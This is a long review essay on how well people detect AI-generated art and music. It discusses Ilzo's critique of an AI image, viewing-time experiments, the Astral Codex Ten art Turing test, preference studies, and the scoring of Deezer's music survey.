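Astral Codex Ten's organiser tried an early version of his art test on a friend, a hobbyist who makes digital art under the name Ilzo. She picked out generated pictures that he had thought were hard to spot. He especially liked one of them, Piotr Binkowski's *Ancient Gate*, but she found it especially bad, so he asked her to explain. Her answer shows how a picture can please one person at first sight but look worse the longer another studies it.

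### Ornament without a reason

"When real pictures have details, the details have logic to them," Ilzo said. The gate has patches of red and blue paint on blank stone, as if the rest had worn off, but she could not tell what it had originally looked like. She guessed that, fully painted, it would resemble a pile of shipping containers. The discs on the left, in the centre and on the right seem meant to match but differ in size and colour. The left column has a sort of door with a massive block above it. The right column, where she expected another door, has two and a half arches.

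Wear is a good test because it implies that the object was once undamaged. A painter can imagine an intact gate and then add the damage, so that the surviving paint gives clues to what is missing. An image model can learn from thousands of photographs how flaking paint looks next to bare stone, without working from any particular intact gate. Each patch then fits the patches around it, as in Kamb and Ganguli's three-legged trousers, but the viewer cannot work out what the whole gate once looked like.

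Painters don't always know what every detail should be either, but Ilzo points out that they "get vague" in those spots, so the viewer's eye isn't drawn there. *Ancient Gate* is detailed even there, which attracts closer looks in places where there is nothing to find. Lorusso (2025) explains in *AI Images and Sketchy Realism* why this is disorienting. Pictures usually progress from rough to finished, so people associate fine detail with work and mistake a photorealistic generated image for a finished product when it is closer to a sketch. Wasielewski (2025), in *What Do AI-Generated Images Want?*, draws on the history of abstract art to make a related argument that generated images are fundamentally abstract and lack specificity.

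If Ilzo is right, generators should do best in styles where vagueness is normal. Most of the best-liked generated pictures in the test were Impressionist, a style in which viewers don't expect each dab of paint in a tree to be a particular leaf. This is only weak evidence, because the test included just one human Impressionist painting for comparison.

Ilzo is also only one observer, and she gave her reasons after reaching her verdict, so they may be rationalisations. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) reports that AI models cited human-like cues that matched their verdicts rather than the truth about each image, and people may do the same. Ilzo's success at spotting the pictures suggests she saw something real, though professional artists as a group scored only 66% on the final test.

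### Pictures that invite questions

In *Lonely Surfaces* (2022), an essay for his newsletter *The Convivial Society*, L. M. Sacasas complains instead that generated images "may startle or surprise" but don't lead him on to "some deeper insight or aesthetic experience" (quoted by NAB Amplify, a broadcasting trade site). He thinks some surfaces arouse a desire to know more but lack the depth to satisfy it. The essay discusses paintings by Rembrandt and Bruegel as well as Jason Allen's *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, a generated picture that won a prize at the Colorado State Fair.

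Sacasas uses "depth" to mean contact with another mind. He can ask what a painting means because someone who shared a world with him made it, though he doesn't think its meaning is limited to what that person intended. For example, a viewer of Bruegel's *The Harvesters* might ask why one man is asleep under a tree while others work. The viewer may never find out, but the question makes sense.

People also return to *The Harvesters* because there is so much to find in it. A Google Arts & Culture employee described to Artnet News being drawn to the foreground at first, then exploring hidden scenes years later in a very high-resolution scan. A generated picture could also give viewers more to find, since a model can fill a landscape with tiny figures. In Sacasas's view, the figures would still be shallow because nobody had a reason for putting them there.

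A person who writes prompts does have reasons, since choosing one picture from many is a decision that a viewer can ask about. According to NAB Amplify, Sacasas dismisses artists' accounts of their prompts, comparing them to talking only about the shape of the brush or the chemistry of the paint. That seems too quick. But Binkowski might be able to explain only why he kept this gate, not why its left column has a door.

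Sacasas returned to the subject in *Feeding on Illusions* (2026), with a scene from a novel by Ursula Le Guin. A wizard says that he could conjure a supper, but that people who eat illusions end up hungrier than before. Sacasas adds that people will recognise a simulation chiefly by how they feel afterwards. An experiment could test that prediction, but his own experience can't settle it because he knew which pictures were generated. He also quotes the writer Mandy Brown's remark that much commercial content is "more or less the same" as AI slop. If human illustrators' work can also leave people unsatisfied, a human maker isn't enough to give a picture depth.

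A picture could pass Ilzo's inspection and still disappoint Sacasas, so experiments on visible flaws are much more relevant to Ilzo's argument than to Sacasas's.

### What longer looks reveal

In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues describe an experiment they ran on a public website in 2024 to test how viewing time affects people's ability to spot generated images. In the main phase, 37,568 people gave about 540,000 answers about 149 real photographs and 450 images from the diffusion models Midjourney, Adobe Firefly and Stable Diffusion. The pictures showed people, alone or in groups. Participants saw one picture at a time, said whether it was real or generated, and then learned the right answer. After the first five pictures, the site randomized the viewing time.

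| Viewing time | Correct on generated images | Correct on real photographs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 72% | 72% |
| 5 seconds | 77% | 77% |
| 10 seconds | 80% | little further change |
| 20 seconds | 82% | little further change |

Participants were more accurate when they looked longer, but one second was enough for most of their improvement over chance. They scored 22 percentage points above chance after one second and eventually reached 32. Longer looks helped much more with some pictures. Participants identified one generated picture 27% of the time after one second and 70% of the time after 20.

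Accuracy on real photographs stopped improving after about five seconds, probably because no single detail can prove that a photograph is real, while a detail such as a sixth finger can show that an image is generated. The plateau also rules out the explanation that people simply grow more suspicious as they look, because they would then have misjudged more of the real photographs.

Kamali and colleagues also report that the share of generated images that passed as real fell from 43% at one second to 17% at 20 seconds. They describe these images in one place as identified less often than chance, and in another as identified at rates consistent with guessing. Only the second description fits easily with the 72% average. If most answers had been wrong on 43% of the images, people would have needed about 89% accuracy on the rest to average 72%.

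Longer looks may have helped partly because of how the team chose the generated images. They generated more than 3,000 and kept those that did not look obviously generated at first glance, but did not choose the real photographs this way.

The team sorted the flaws into five kinds, then labelled the flaws in the 218 harder images, those with accuracy below 80%. They also had a language model sort participants' written reasons for thinking a picture was generated.

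| Kind of flaw | Examples | Share of harder images | Share of comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomical | Extra fingers, a very long neck | 51% | 61% |
| Stylistic | Waxy skin, cinematic lighting | 39% | 30% |
| Functional | Slack guitar strings, a rucksack strap that merges into a jacket | 59% | 21% |
| Physical | Shadows that point in different directions | 9% | 15% |
| Sociocultural | Swimwear at a funeral, the wrong military uniform | 6% | 4% |

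The last two columns are not exactly comparable because the comments also covered other pictures, including real ones. Still, people mentioned bodies far more than objects, although objects were more often wrong. A picture of a tennis player had a lopsided racket with loose strings, but only 54% of answers were right. Another picture had a faulty hand, an odd table and strange wall panels, but only 38% of answers were right.

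Functional flaws are the closest to what Ilzo disliked in the gate, since a racket with loose strings looks like a racket but doesn't work as one. Extra viewing time also helped most with these flaws. Accuracy improved by 18% between one second and unlimited time, compared with 11% for anatomical or stylistic flaws. Functional flaws often lie away from the main subject, so viewers, who can look at only a few places in the first second, may miss them.

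Kamali and colleagues conclude that complex scenes are easier to identify as generated because a model has more chances to go wrong. Their averages only partly support this. Accuracy on generated images was 72.7% for portraits, 77.2% for full-length figures and 76.2% for posed groups, but only 73.4% for candid groups, the most complex kind. The way images were selected may explain this, since a difficult scene had to come out unusually well to be included in the test. The team had so much trouble generating groups with Stable Diffusion that three-quarters of the images they used from it were portraits.

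They measured the effect of this curation directly by generating 482 new images from 39 of their prompts and keeping them all. The hand-picked images were harder to detect than 84% of the new ones. People had identified the most deceptive originals only 30% to 50% of the time, but accuracy was 31 percentage points higher on uncurated images from the same prompts. In 2024, then, AI images would have been far easier to detect if somebody posted every output rather than only the best.

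The experiment's results apply less to art, since a painter may loosen a racket's strings on purpose. The main analysis also left out 68 generated images that participants identified with over 90% accuracy, so it understates how easily people could spot the full set. Participants had come to the site to catch fakes, and they did not say whether they liked a picture less after finding the flaw, which is what a critic who calls generated work hollow would most want to know.

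### Do current models still make these mistakes?

Image models have improved greatly since 2024. In *Qwen-Image-Bench* (2026), professional annotators scored OpenAI's GPT Image 1 at 5.2 out of 10 for image quality and GPT Image 2 at 9.5. Their scores for how faithfully the models depicted the real world rose from 5.0 to 8.8. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows images generated between 2022 and November 2025 from the same prompt, for a person explaining a diagram of cell division in a lab meeting. The images look steadily more realistic over that period.

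Detection has become harder as well. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Högemann and colleagues in which people identified far fewer images from more advanced models. The pictures showed everyday subjects such as landscapes, buildings and interiors. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people to classify real photographs and carefully selected Midjourney images. They took about seven seconds per image and were right 54% of the time. Kamali's participants did much better, but the two experiments used different pictures and chose them by different rules, so the gap doesn't measure two years of progress.

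Image generators still make visible errors. For *SalArt-VQA*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) collected about 13,000 images, mainly from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein, and found conspicuous errors including extra fingers, merged limbs, collapsed shapes and impossible reflections. Imagen 4 produced the fewest structural errors, and Midjourney's were most often in hands and limbs. The final set contains about 330 flawed images from this collection, but that is not an error rate, because the researchers deliberately asked for difficult scenes, such as a horse turning through a narrow farm gate, and kept only pictures with one clear flaw that was easy to describe.

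The remaining errors may also be harder for ordinary viewers to find. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of generated faces, untrained people could spot images from models whose overall style was obviously wrong, but they needed training to catch images from models whose errors were mostly in local texture. Flaws that only trained viewers can see can't explain why untrained viewers find a picture empty. According to the study, any fixed list of artifacts will also soon be out of date.

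Most people, though, see the pictures that others choose to publish, which are often not the best that models can make. *On AI Kitsch* (Davis, 2026) describes illustrations in presentations, articles and videos that make no sense, including a world map with Ireland labelled "AFRICA" and a computer monitor with sticky notes in the middle of its screen. People who see enough of these may reasonably come to expect such mistakes in generated pictures, even if the latest models rarely make them.

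### Does a whole song hold together?

Close attention should matter more for songs than for pictures, because a listener has to remember what came earlier to follow a song's structure. A generator could make every five-second stretch sound right and still produce a song that doesn't develop.

In a typical pop song, the second verse repeats the tune of the first with words that move the story on. The chorus returns often enough for people to learn it. A contrasting passage, the bridge, then holds it back so that the last chorus sounds like an arrival. Ilzo's question about the gate works here too. A listener can ask why the key changes at a certain point, or why the drums drop out. If the song has no long-range plan, the key may change before the last chorus only because keys often change there. (Plenty of human songwriters have done the same.)

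Some generators, such as ACE-Step, plan a song before producing the sound. That should help put the sections in a sensible order, but an outline doesn't by itself make the last chorus feel different from the first. Favero and colleagues' work on wider context suggests that song generators would learn such long-range connections late. But that work did not cover music, and songs may be easier to learn because they repeat so much.

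None of the picture experiments can settle this, but a shuffling test could. Researchers could move the bridge or swap two verses in matched sets of generated and human songs, then ask people who have never heard the songs how coherent each version sounds. If shuffling made the human songs less coherent by a wider margin, that would show they contain more long-range structure for a careful listener to find. If it made little difference to either set, such structure would matter less to listeners than critics suppose, which is possible given how quickly people decide whether they like a song.

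The missing quality may also have little to do with structure. Taste of Country's complaints about "Walk My Walk" mostly concerned its lyrics. In 2022, the newsletter writer Dan Cohen accepted that a generator might produce the chords and melody of a decent song about envy and marriage, but he doubted that it could match the plaintiveness of Dolly Parton's "Jolene" without her experience of life. Listeners can hear that quality in Parton's first line, so if generated songs lack it, people should be able to notice without listening closely.

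### Mistakes in human work

Human works contain oddities too, and people who are looking for signs of a machine will find them. In Kamali's experiment, about a quarter of the answers on real photographs were wrong, and for one photograph only 28% were right. AI models can overreact to oddities too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most sensitive of the 20 models that Zhang and colleagues tested, reported a conspicuous flaw in 99% of the flawed images but also in half of the ordinary photographs. Three human raters made almost no mistakes on either kind, which shows that people can tell a glaring error from a harmless oddity, at least when the flawed images were chosen for their glaring errors.

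Astral Codex Ten's test included a famous painting, Ingres's *The Apotheosis of Homer* (1827), which 60% of participants judged to be AI-generated. The temple in the painting has the letters "OMHP" on it, which look to an English reader like the garbled text in many generated pictures. The letters may not explain every wrong answer.

The case fits Ilzo's argument surprisingly well. The letters spell Homer's name in Greek, so a viewer who looks into them discovers that Ingres had a reason to include them. Studying the meaningless text on a shirt in one of Kamali's generated images reveals no such reason. The anatomy in Savoldo's painting of the dead Christ is a harder case for Ilzo's argument, because it stays wrong however long anyone looks. Even so, a viewer can see what Savoldo was trying to paint, and Ilzo could not say the same of the ornaments on the gate.

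But choosing Ingres and Savoldo for the comparison favors human art. An illustrator with two days to paint a fantasy temple may also copy ornaments without knowing what they mean, and image models have presumably learned from many such pictures. A fairer test would ask people like Ilzo to inspect *Ancient Gate* alongside gates that illustrators had painted quickly for a similar purpose, without knowing which was which. If the illustrators' gates had the same unexplained doors and mismatched discs, her complaint would apply to hasty decoration in general.

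Researchers would also need to find out whether flaws spoil a picture for people who aren't looking for them. Zhang and colleagues have already made 119 pairs of generated images that are identical except for one damaged body part, such as a hand or a face. Researchers could show each person only one version, for either one second or 20, to test whether the flaw makes people like the picture less and whether that takes time. If ratings barely differed, such flaws would mainly be clues to a picture's origin, and critics would need another explanation for why it feels empty.

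Viewers' willingness to excuse flaws may matter as much as the flaws. Someone who knows that Savoldo painted a distorted body can attribute the distortion to his training, or to a wish to make the scene more painful, and keep looking. They would have much less reason to excuse it if they thought a machine had made the image.

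## Can viewers tell generated pictures from human-made art?

In most tests, viewers shown unlabeled art do only slightly better than chance at telling whether a person or a machine made it. But accuracy varies widely by picture, from those that fool nearly everyone to those that fool almost nobody, and a few people score far above the rest.

### The 2024 AI Art Turing Test

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, gave his readers the best-known of these tests in the autumn of 2024. He planned to use five human and five generated pictures in each of four styles: Renaissance, 19th-century, abstract or modern, and digital. AI artists sent him so many good submissions that he raised the total from 40 to 50, with 24 human works and 26 generated ones. The human works ranged from an Italian panel of about 1435 to recent fantasy art from the web, and included paintings by Gauguin, Klee and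 Basquiat.

Alexander left out generated pictures with obvious flaws and human works that would have been too easy to identify. He avoided readable text, complicated poses and pop art, because generators of the time handled these badly. He also avoided most generated pictures in the "house style" of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, a style he thought everyone already recognised. By his account, the test therefore measured whether people could notice subtle differences in style and quality, and pictures in everyday life often contain more clues.

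The median score was 60% and the mean was 60.6%. Chen and colleagues report that participants called 63% of the human works human, but also called 42% of the generated ones human. *AI Art Turing Test* (2024), which introduces a more convenient version of the test, points out that Alexander left skipped pictures out of the scores, so people could raise theirs by skipping hard ones. This can't have mattered much, since participants judged almost 49 of the 50 pictures on average.

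Alexander concluded that AI artists had easily passed the Turing test, reasoning that Alan Turing would have been satisfied if a machine fooled 30% of people. Gajewska (2025), in *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence*, describes the 30% as Turing's forecast of how machines would do in a five-minute conversation by the end of the twentieth century. She adds that later writers have set the bar at 50%, where judges can do no better than guess. In this test, the 2024 generators came close to 50% but did not reach it.

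Participants also named their favourite picture. The top choice, with only 7% of the votes, was a picture of a riverside café generated by a reader named Jack Galler, and another of his pictures came second. Six of the top ten were generated. The overall preference for generated pictures was slight, since they made up 52% of the set and received 56% of the votes. Without the Impressionist pictures, human works would have taken the top two places and six of the top ten.

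The two most popular pictures among the 1,278 people who gave AI art the lowest possible rating were also generated. But only 47% of this group chose a generated picture as their favourite, slightly less than if they had picked at random. The full count therefore does not support Alexander's conclusion that they preferred generated pictures when they didn't know which were which. He suggests that they may really be tired of the many bad AI pictures online, which his hand-picked set did not represent.

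### Style as a misleading cue

Alexander had warned participants that every style included both human-made and generated pictures, so looking like an oil painting was not evidence that a person had made the picture. Participants still relied on style. He estimates that if exactly half the pictures in each style had been human-made, participants would have called 75% of the 19th-century pictures human-made but only 31% of the digital ones.

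| Picture | Maker | Called human by |
|---|---|---|
| *Paris Scene* | Generated (Jack Galler) | 84% |
| *Riverside Cafe* | Generated (Jack Galler) | 69% |
| *Entrance to the Village of Osny* (1882) | Paul Gauguin | 49% |
| *The Apotheosis of Homer* (1827) | Jean-Auguste-Dominique Ingres | 40% |
| *Victorian Megaship* (digital) | Mitchell Stuart | 16% |
| *Ancient Gate* (digital) | Generated (Piotr Binkowski) | 9% |

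The Ingres painting is an exception to the pattern. Most participants thought it was AI-generated, although it looks like the 19th-century work it is, whereas 85% recognised Asher Durand's 1848 landscape of the Hudson Valley as human. The Greek lettering in the Ingres apparently outweighed its style. Alexander would normally have excluded a picture with text, but he wanted to know how many people this one would mislead.

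A person who called every oil painting human and every digital picture AI would score about 50% on a balanced test, no worse than guessing, but the rule can lead people to ignore better evidence. It may be sensible outside the test, since nearly every oil painting in a museum is by a person, while a picture of a dragon on a social media feed could easily be generated. Participants may have kept using the rule in the test, which Alexander had designed so that it wouldn't help.

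Cunningham (2025), in *An eye for AI*, found a similar bias among 406 American adults. They saw five pictures from DALL-E 3 and five human works that matched them in style and composition, and identified the source correctly 53.5% of the time. They recognized 66% of the generated pictures, which implies that they were right about only 41% of the human works. They often mistook human digital art for AI, so part of their success with the generated pictures came from suspicion of digital art in general.

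Style does not fully explain how Alexander's participants judged the pictures. Chen and colleagues grouped his 50 pictures by which people tended to call them human, without using the pictures' true source. One group of 18 was mixed and included all seven human digital works. Of the other three groups, one contained only human works (17) and two contained only generated pictures (11 and 4). If people had responded only to style, Galler's Impressionist scenes should have ended up among the human paintings. Some participants therefore seem to have noticed a further difference, even though most people called those scenes human. That difference may not be typical of AI, because three people had generated all 15 pictures in the two AI groups. Some participants had also seen the famous paintings before.

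### How the choice of pictures moves the score

The score of 60% depends heavily on which pictures Alexander used. Averaging the results that Chen and colleagues list for each picture shows how much:

| Pictures | Number | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Human works other than digital art | 17 | 72% |
| Human digital art | 7 | 42% |
| Generated by Jack Galler | 8 | 34% |
| Generated by Ryan Wise, another reader | 9 | 59% |
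| Generated, from the hobbyist sites NightCafe and PixAI | 5 | 83% |

(The other four generated pictures came from elsewhere, or Alexander had lost track of their source.)

If Alexander had tested people on equal numbers of Galler's pictures and human digital works, and they had answered as they did in the real test, they would have scored about 38%, well below chance. With the hobbyist sites' pictures and the older human works instead, they would have scored about 78%. Alexander could have found the same participants very bad or fairly good at spotting AI art, depending on which of the 50 pictures he used.

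Galler mostly imitated traditional painting, while the pictures from the hobbyist sites mostly looked digital, so much of this gap comes from the style error. His skill and patience in choosing pictures may account for some of the rest. Data from eleven thousand participants can show very precisely how hard these 50 pictures were to judge, but it is much weaker evidence of how hard other pictures would be.

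### Why five people could score 98%

Five of the 11,000 participants got 49 of the 50 pictures right. The average score was 60%, and these five raised it by less than 0.02 percentage points.

These five participants must have had some advantage over the typical one, because luck can't explain their scores. If all 11,000 participants had each had a 60% chance of judging any picture correctly, the best score would have been about 85%, and the chance of anyone reaching 98% would have been a few in a million.

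The five may have done better because they have an exceptional eye, as Alexander was inclined to think. But he had posted the answers online, nobody supervised the test, and the released data don't show whether anyone took it twice. Some people may also have recognised many of the human works. The five would need to repeat their success on new pictures to show that they can see a difference that others miss.

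Larger groups showed less skill, but their results are more reliable. Professional artists scored 66%, people who hated AI art 64%, and professional artists who hated it 68%. Alexander suggests that some people hate AI art because they have an artist's eye for small faults, as Ilzo seemed to. People who dislike AI art may also have learned its typical features by paying attention to it. People who regularly generated or criticised AI pictures scored about 65%, so experience with AI art seems to help people whatever they think of it.

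Participants' reported strategies made little difference to their scores. Those who looked for small errors, such as misshapen hands, scored 62%, as did those who looked for telltale textures. Those who assumed that good or creative art was human scored 59%. Alexander had already removed the most obvious errors, so looking for them was less likely to help than it would have been with pictures found online.

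### When people like the picture that looks generated

Alexander's participants knew they were looking for AI, which may have affected which pictures they liked. Van Hees, Grootswagers and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Human perception of art in the age of artificial intelligence* by using separate groups. They paired each of 50 lesser-known works by famous painters, in styles from Baroque to Post-Impressionism, with a picture from DALL-E 2, an early generator that OpenAI has since replaced. They used prompts such as "Paul Cezanne style still life painting".

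One group of 127 students chose the picture they liked more in each pair, without knowing that AI was involved. A second group of 137 was asked to pick out the generated picture. The first group preferred the generated pictures (d = 0.48), and the second identified them slightly more often than chance (d = 0.31), where d is the distance of the average score from 50%, in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 68 in 100 people in the first group chose the generated picture more than half the time, as did about 62 in 100 in the second.

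In pairs where the first group preferred the generated picture more often, the second group also identified it more often, with a correlation of 0.42. This is odd because one might expect a flaw that reveals a picture as generated to also make it less attractive.

Van Hees and colleagues think that the same visual features made the pictures both appealing and recognisable as generated. They suggest that DALL-E 2 learned what people tend to like because it was trained on pictures that were already popular. For example, a generated still life might have rounder apples and a neater arrangement than a real Cézanne. The first group would find it pleasant, while the second would think it too neat for Cézanne. Differences in brightness, contrast and a simple measure of visual complexity did not explain the correlation, so the features remain unknown.

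The second group may also have known less about AI pictures than their score suggests. Suppose they had no idea what generated pictures look like and assumed that a computer would make the more polished one. They would be right only when the generated picture was more polished. If polish also made pictures more popular, this guess would produce the same correlation. It would also produce a score above chance, because the generated picture was the more popular one overall. The experiment can't distinguish this guess from knowledge of how AI pictures look.

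In Alexander's test, between 65% and 84% of participants thought a human had made each of the five most popular generated pictures. Most of the five were Impressionist, a style that participants assumed was human. Van Hees and colleagues removed that clue by matching the style within each pair. Individuals also tended to believe that a human had made their own favourite, as Chen and colleagues found. The link between a picture's appeal and people's ability to detect its origin therefore depends on the pictures and on how people compare them.

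Two features of the van Hees experiment favoured the generated pictures. First, the human works were ones that the art site WikiArt did not list as famous, while the generated ones had to look typical of the painter. A very Monet-like garden might be paired with one of Monet's less famous works, and people tend to like typical forms quickly. Second, the pictures were only 200 pixels square, and people judged 100 pairs in about five minutes, or three seconds per pair. Someone who preferred the generated garden might feel differently if they saw large prints and had more time.

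People can also prefer generated pictures without being able to identify them. Grassini and Koivisto (2024), in *Understanding how personality traits, experiences, and attitudes shape negative bias*, had 201 people rate pictures in styles such as Cubism and Impressionism. The generated pictures scored 59 out of 100 for liking and the human ones 47. On a scale from 0 ("most likely human") to 100 ("most likely AI"), the generated pictures scored 42 and the human ones 43, so people found the generated pictures very slightly more human. Grassini and Koivisto warn against generalising from their images to AI art as a whole.

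### Comparing pairs and single pictures

Gajewska tested 46 Polish master's students in cognitive science or computer science. She calls her test a Lovelace test, after Ada Lovelace's view that a machine has to create something new to count as intelligent. She used pictures OpenAI had published to show off DALL-E 2. The students were right 75% of the time when they saw a generated picture beside a human-made one, but only 46% of the time when they saw single pictures.

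Gajewska suggests that pairs are easier because people can compare the two pictures. Comparison does help in general, but it explains little of this gap, since on the usual statistical model someone who judges 60% of single pictures correctly should judge 64% of pairs correctly. The rest probably comes from the particular pictures, because she used only five pairs and three single pictures. In one pair, 93% of the students correctly told Gustav Klimt's *The Kiss* from a generated variation on it, perhaps because they knew the original. Among the single pictures, 78% thought a generated image of a puppy drinking coffee in a diner, in the style of Edward Hopper, was human-made.

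A larger test by Huang, Shen and Gan (2026), in *Judging AI-generated paintings*, has a similar weakness. They used the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 to imitate six paintings closely, sometimes starting from the painting itself, and chose the six best matches from 120 attempts. The 356 participants picked out the generated version 54.9% of the time. That is reliably above chance, but it depends on a single pair, in which 86% of participants could tell Frans Hals's *The Merry Drinker*, with its loose brushwork, from a smoother imitation. Without that pair, the average falls to 48.7%.

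At the other extreme, 67% of participants thought that Grant Wood's *American Gothic* (1930) was the generated picture. Guessing would have produced a nearly even split, so something about the painting must have misled them. Huang and colleagues suggest that its smooth modelling, stiff poses and tidy geometry fit what people expect from AI. Noll's viewers made a related mistake in the 1960s, when they took the more orderly Mondrian for the computer's work.

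### Does art training help?

Artists scored about six points higher than the average participant in Alexander's test, but other studies don't show a steady improvement with training. In Huang's test, people with no art background scored 47%, people with some background 58%, and people with professional training 53%. The last group had only 57 members, and its score did not differ reliably from either of the others. Van Hees and colleagues found no reliable link between experience of art and the ability to detect generated pictures.

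Razak (2026), in *Distinguishing Human From Machine*, tested 33 American-style public high school students who were taking visual arts courses. They correctly identified 60% of the 12 pictures overall but only 50% of the generated ones, which implies about 70% for the human works. Cunningham found the reverse pattern. The students looked for distorted anatomy and overly smooth surfaces, but these clues were unreliable in good generated pictures.

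Some experts may do much better than artists as a group. *Organic or Diffused* (2024) cites several reports of experts who could consistently spot AI images passed off as human art. But studying the history of painting, or learning to paint, does not necessarily teach someone to recognize the patterns typical of a particular generator's images.

### Where detection stands now

AI-generated images have become harder to spot. Das reports, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, that American adults identify images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but images from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time. People who learned to recognise AI images in the early days would therefore be wrong to trust that skill now.

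Pavão's experiment of December 2025 produced the same figure with deliberately difficult images of people. He used captions from real photographs as prompts for Midjourney v7, ran each prompt several times, and kept the most realistic results. Users correctly identified 56% of the real photographs and 52% of the generated ones, and accuracy on individual images ranged from 26% to 87%. Taking the 20-image test more than once barely helped. Quick answers were close to random and slower ones were more often right, but people may have taken longer over images in which they had already noticed something wrong.

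Pavão defends his selection by arguing that people who share generated portraits usually post their most realistic ones. That argument is reasonable for estimating how often people will be fooled online, but less helpful for judging Midjourney's usual output, since he says many of the rejected images still looked artificial.

People can still do well on other recent images. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, mixed real portrait photographs with portraits from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3, both available in July 2025. Participants were right 85% of the time on average, and half of them scored 90% or more. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* reports that they were right on 80% of ChatGPT's portraits and 89% of Imagen's. These results differ so much from Pavão's that no single detection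 rate can describe all recent AI images.

Both of these experiments used photographs, and the published tests of art lag behind the generators. Huang and colleagues collected answers in March 2025 but didn't publish the results until October 2026. In April 2026, between those dates, OpenAI released GPT Image 2, which *A New Top Banana* (Toback, 2026) described as a full generation ahead. The DALL-E 2 experiments and Alexander's test are therefore out of date, and their scores probably overestimate how well ordinary viewers would do against carefully chosen pictures from today's best models.

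## Can listeners tell generated songs from human-made ones?

In November 2025 the streaming service Deezer (2025) announced that 97% of people could not tell fully AI-generated music from human-made music, based on an Ipsos survey that played three tracks to 9,000 adults in eight countries. The Star's *Are you listening to bots?* (2025) reported the result under a headline calling AI music "virtually undetectable", and in 2026 BGR's *AI-Generated Music Is Everywhere* repeated that only 3% of listeners could tell the difference. But the figure depends heavily on how the test was scored, and it doesn't mean that 3% of people can hear a difference and the rest guess.

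### How Deezer and Ipsos scored the answers

All three tracks were rock music, according to TechCentral.ie's *Research finds many listeners can't tell difference between real and AI-generated music* (2025). Two were generated, and the third came from a 1970 album by the British band Juicy Lucy. O'Brien's *97 percent of people struggle to identify AI music* reports that participants had to say which tracks, if any, were completely AI-generated. They failed unless they were right about all three. Someone who identified only one of the generated tracks and correctly called the Juicy Lucy track human therefore counted as unable to tell the difference.

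A person who tossed a coin for each track would get all three right one time in eight, or 12.5%. If all 9,000 participants had done this, about 1,125 would have passed, but only about 270 did. The scoring is also hard on people who can hear a difference, as a simple calculation shows (it assumes that a listener is equally good at all three tracks and judges each one separately):

| Chance of being right about each track | Right about all three | Counted as unable to tell |
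|---|---|---|
| 31% | 3% | 97% |
| 50% (guessing) | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 75% | 42% | 58% |
| 90% | 73% | 27% |

A score of 3% is so far below 12.5% that something must have pushed people towards wrong answers. They may have assumed that most music is human-made. If they identified each generated track correctly only 20% of the time, and the human track 75% of the time, 3% of them would get all three right. A "not sure" option would also have lowered the score. Someone choosing at random among "AI", "human" and "not sure" would get all three right only 3.7% of the time. Deezer's announcement gives neither the wording of the question nor the scores for each track, so it is hard to say more.

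O'Brien got the three tracks from Deezer and played them to ten people. One person got all three right, and 43% of the individual judgments were correct, which is about what guessing would produce in such a small group. Several people said one song was so terrible, and so obviously AI, that they suspected a trap and wrongly called it real.

Deezer had an interest in the result because it labels AI music with its own detection software and has applied for two patents on the technology. That doesn't suggest anyone tampered with the answers, but requiring listeners to judge all three tracks correctly produced a much more dramatic headline than the share of correct judgments would have. Three rock tracks are also too few to represent generated music.

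### Songs that Suno users chose to share

Figueiredo and colleagues ran a more informative test in June and July 2025. They collected songs that users of the generator Suno had posted on Reddit between July 2023 and February 2025, so the researchers had no control over how people made them, though users had presumably posted the ones they liked. The human songs were by independent artists on the website Jamendo and came from a 2019 collection, which predates Suno.

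Each listener heard two kinds of pairs, each with one generated and one human song. For the random pairs, the team took one song from each source in pop, rock, hip-hop, electronic music and metal, and combined them at random, so about four in five of these pairs would mix genres. For the similar pairs, software turned each recording into a list of numbers describing its sound and compared the lists within each genre. Fewer than 2.5% of pairs were similar enough to qualify, and the team chose ten of the closest by hand.

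Listeners judged two random and two similar pairs in shuffled order. For each pair, they could answer that the first song, the second, both or neither was generated, or that they could not say. An attention check in a fifth pair used the opening of Beethoven's Fifth Symphony and a song whose opening words state that it is not human.

Of the 653 people who logged in, 504 reached the fifth pair. The team kept the 337 who knew Beethoven's Fifth and answered correctly, then removed 29 who had heard any of the other songs before. The first step reasonably excluded inattentive people, but it also excluded anyone who did not know the Beethoven, so the remaining 308 probably knew more about music than the general public.

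| | Random pairs | Similar pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All songs | 53% correct | 66% correct |
| Songs with lyrics only | 53% correct | 75% correct |

The 53% is not reliably different from the 50% that guessing would give. But these percentages count only the 57% of answers in which a listener picked one song as generated. The other answers were "both" (20%), "neither" (16%) or that the listener could not say (7%), and all of these were wrong. Counting every answer, listeners were right 34% of the time. That figure has no obvious chance level, because choosing at random among the five options would score 20%, while always tossing a coin between the two songs would score 50%.

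Leaving out 43% of the answers could also distort the comparison between random and similar pairs, because listeners may have been more willing to commit to an answer on one kind. The team's simplest statistical model, which includes every answer, implies that listeners were right about 31% of the time on random pairs and 38% on similar ones. That gap is about 7 percentage points, compared with 13 when those answers are left out.

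Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that similarity itself makes generated songs easier to identify. Their evidence is suggestive, but the similar pairs and the random pairs used different songs, and those in the similar pairs may have been easier to identify anyway. When their main model allowed for some pairs being harder than others, a gap this large could arise by chance about one time in ten. Using the same songs in both kinds of pairs would be a better test.

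### Why a similar song might help

There is good reason, though, to expect listeners to do better when the two songs are similar. *From perceptual rule transformation to listener attribution judgments* (Chang and Jing, 2026) cites an earlier study in which people were more likely to attribute electronic music to AI. Suppose a listener has this habit and also notices a faint metallic ring in generated songs. She gives a song three points of suspicion for an electronic style and one for the ring. If she compares a human electronic track with a generated rock song, the human track gets three points and the generated one gets one, so she picks the wrong song. If both tracks are electronic, each gets three points for style, and the extra point for the ring leads her to the generated one.

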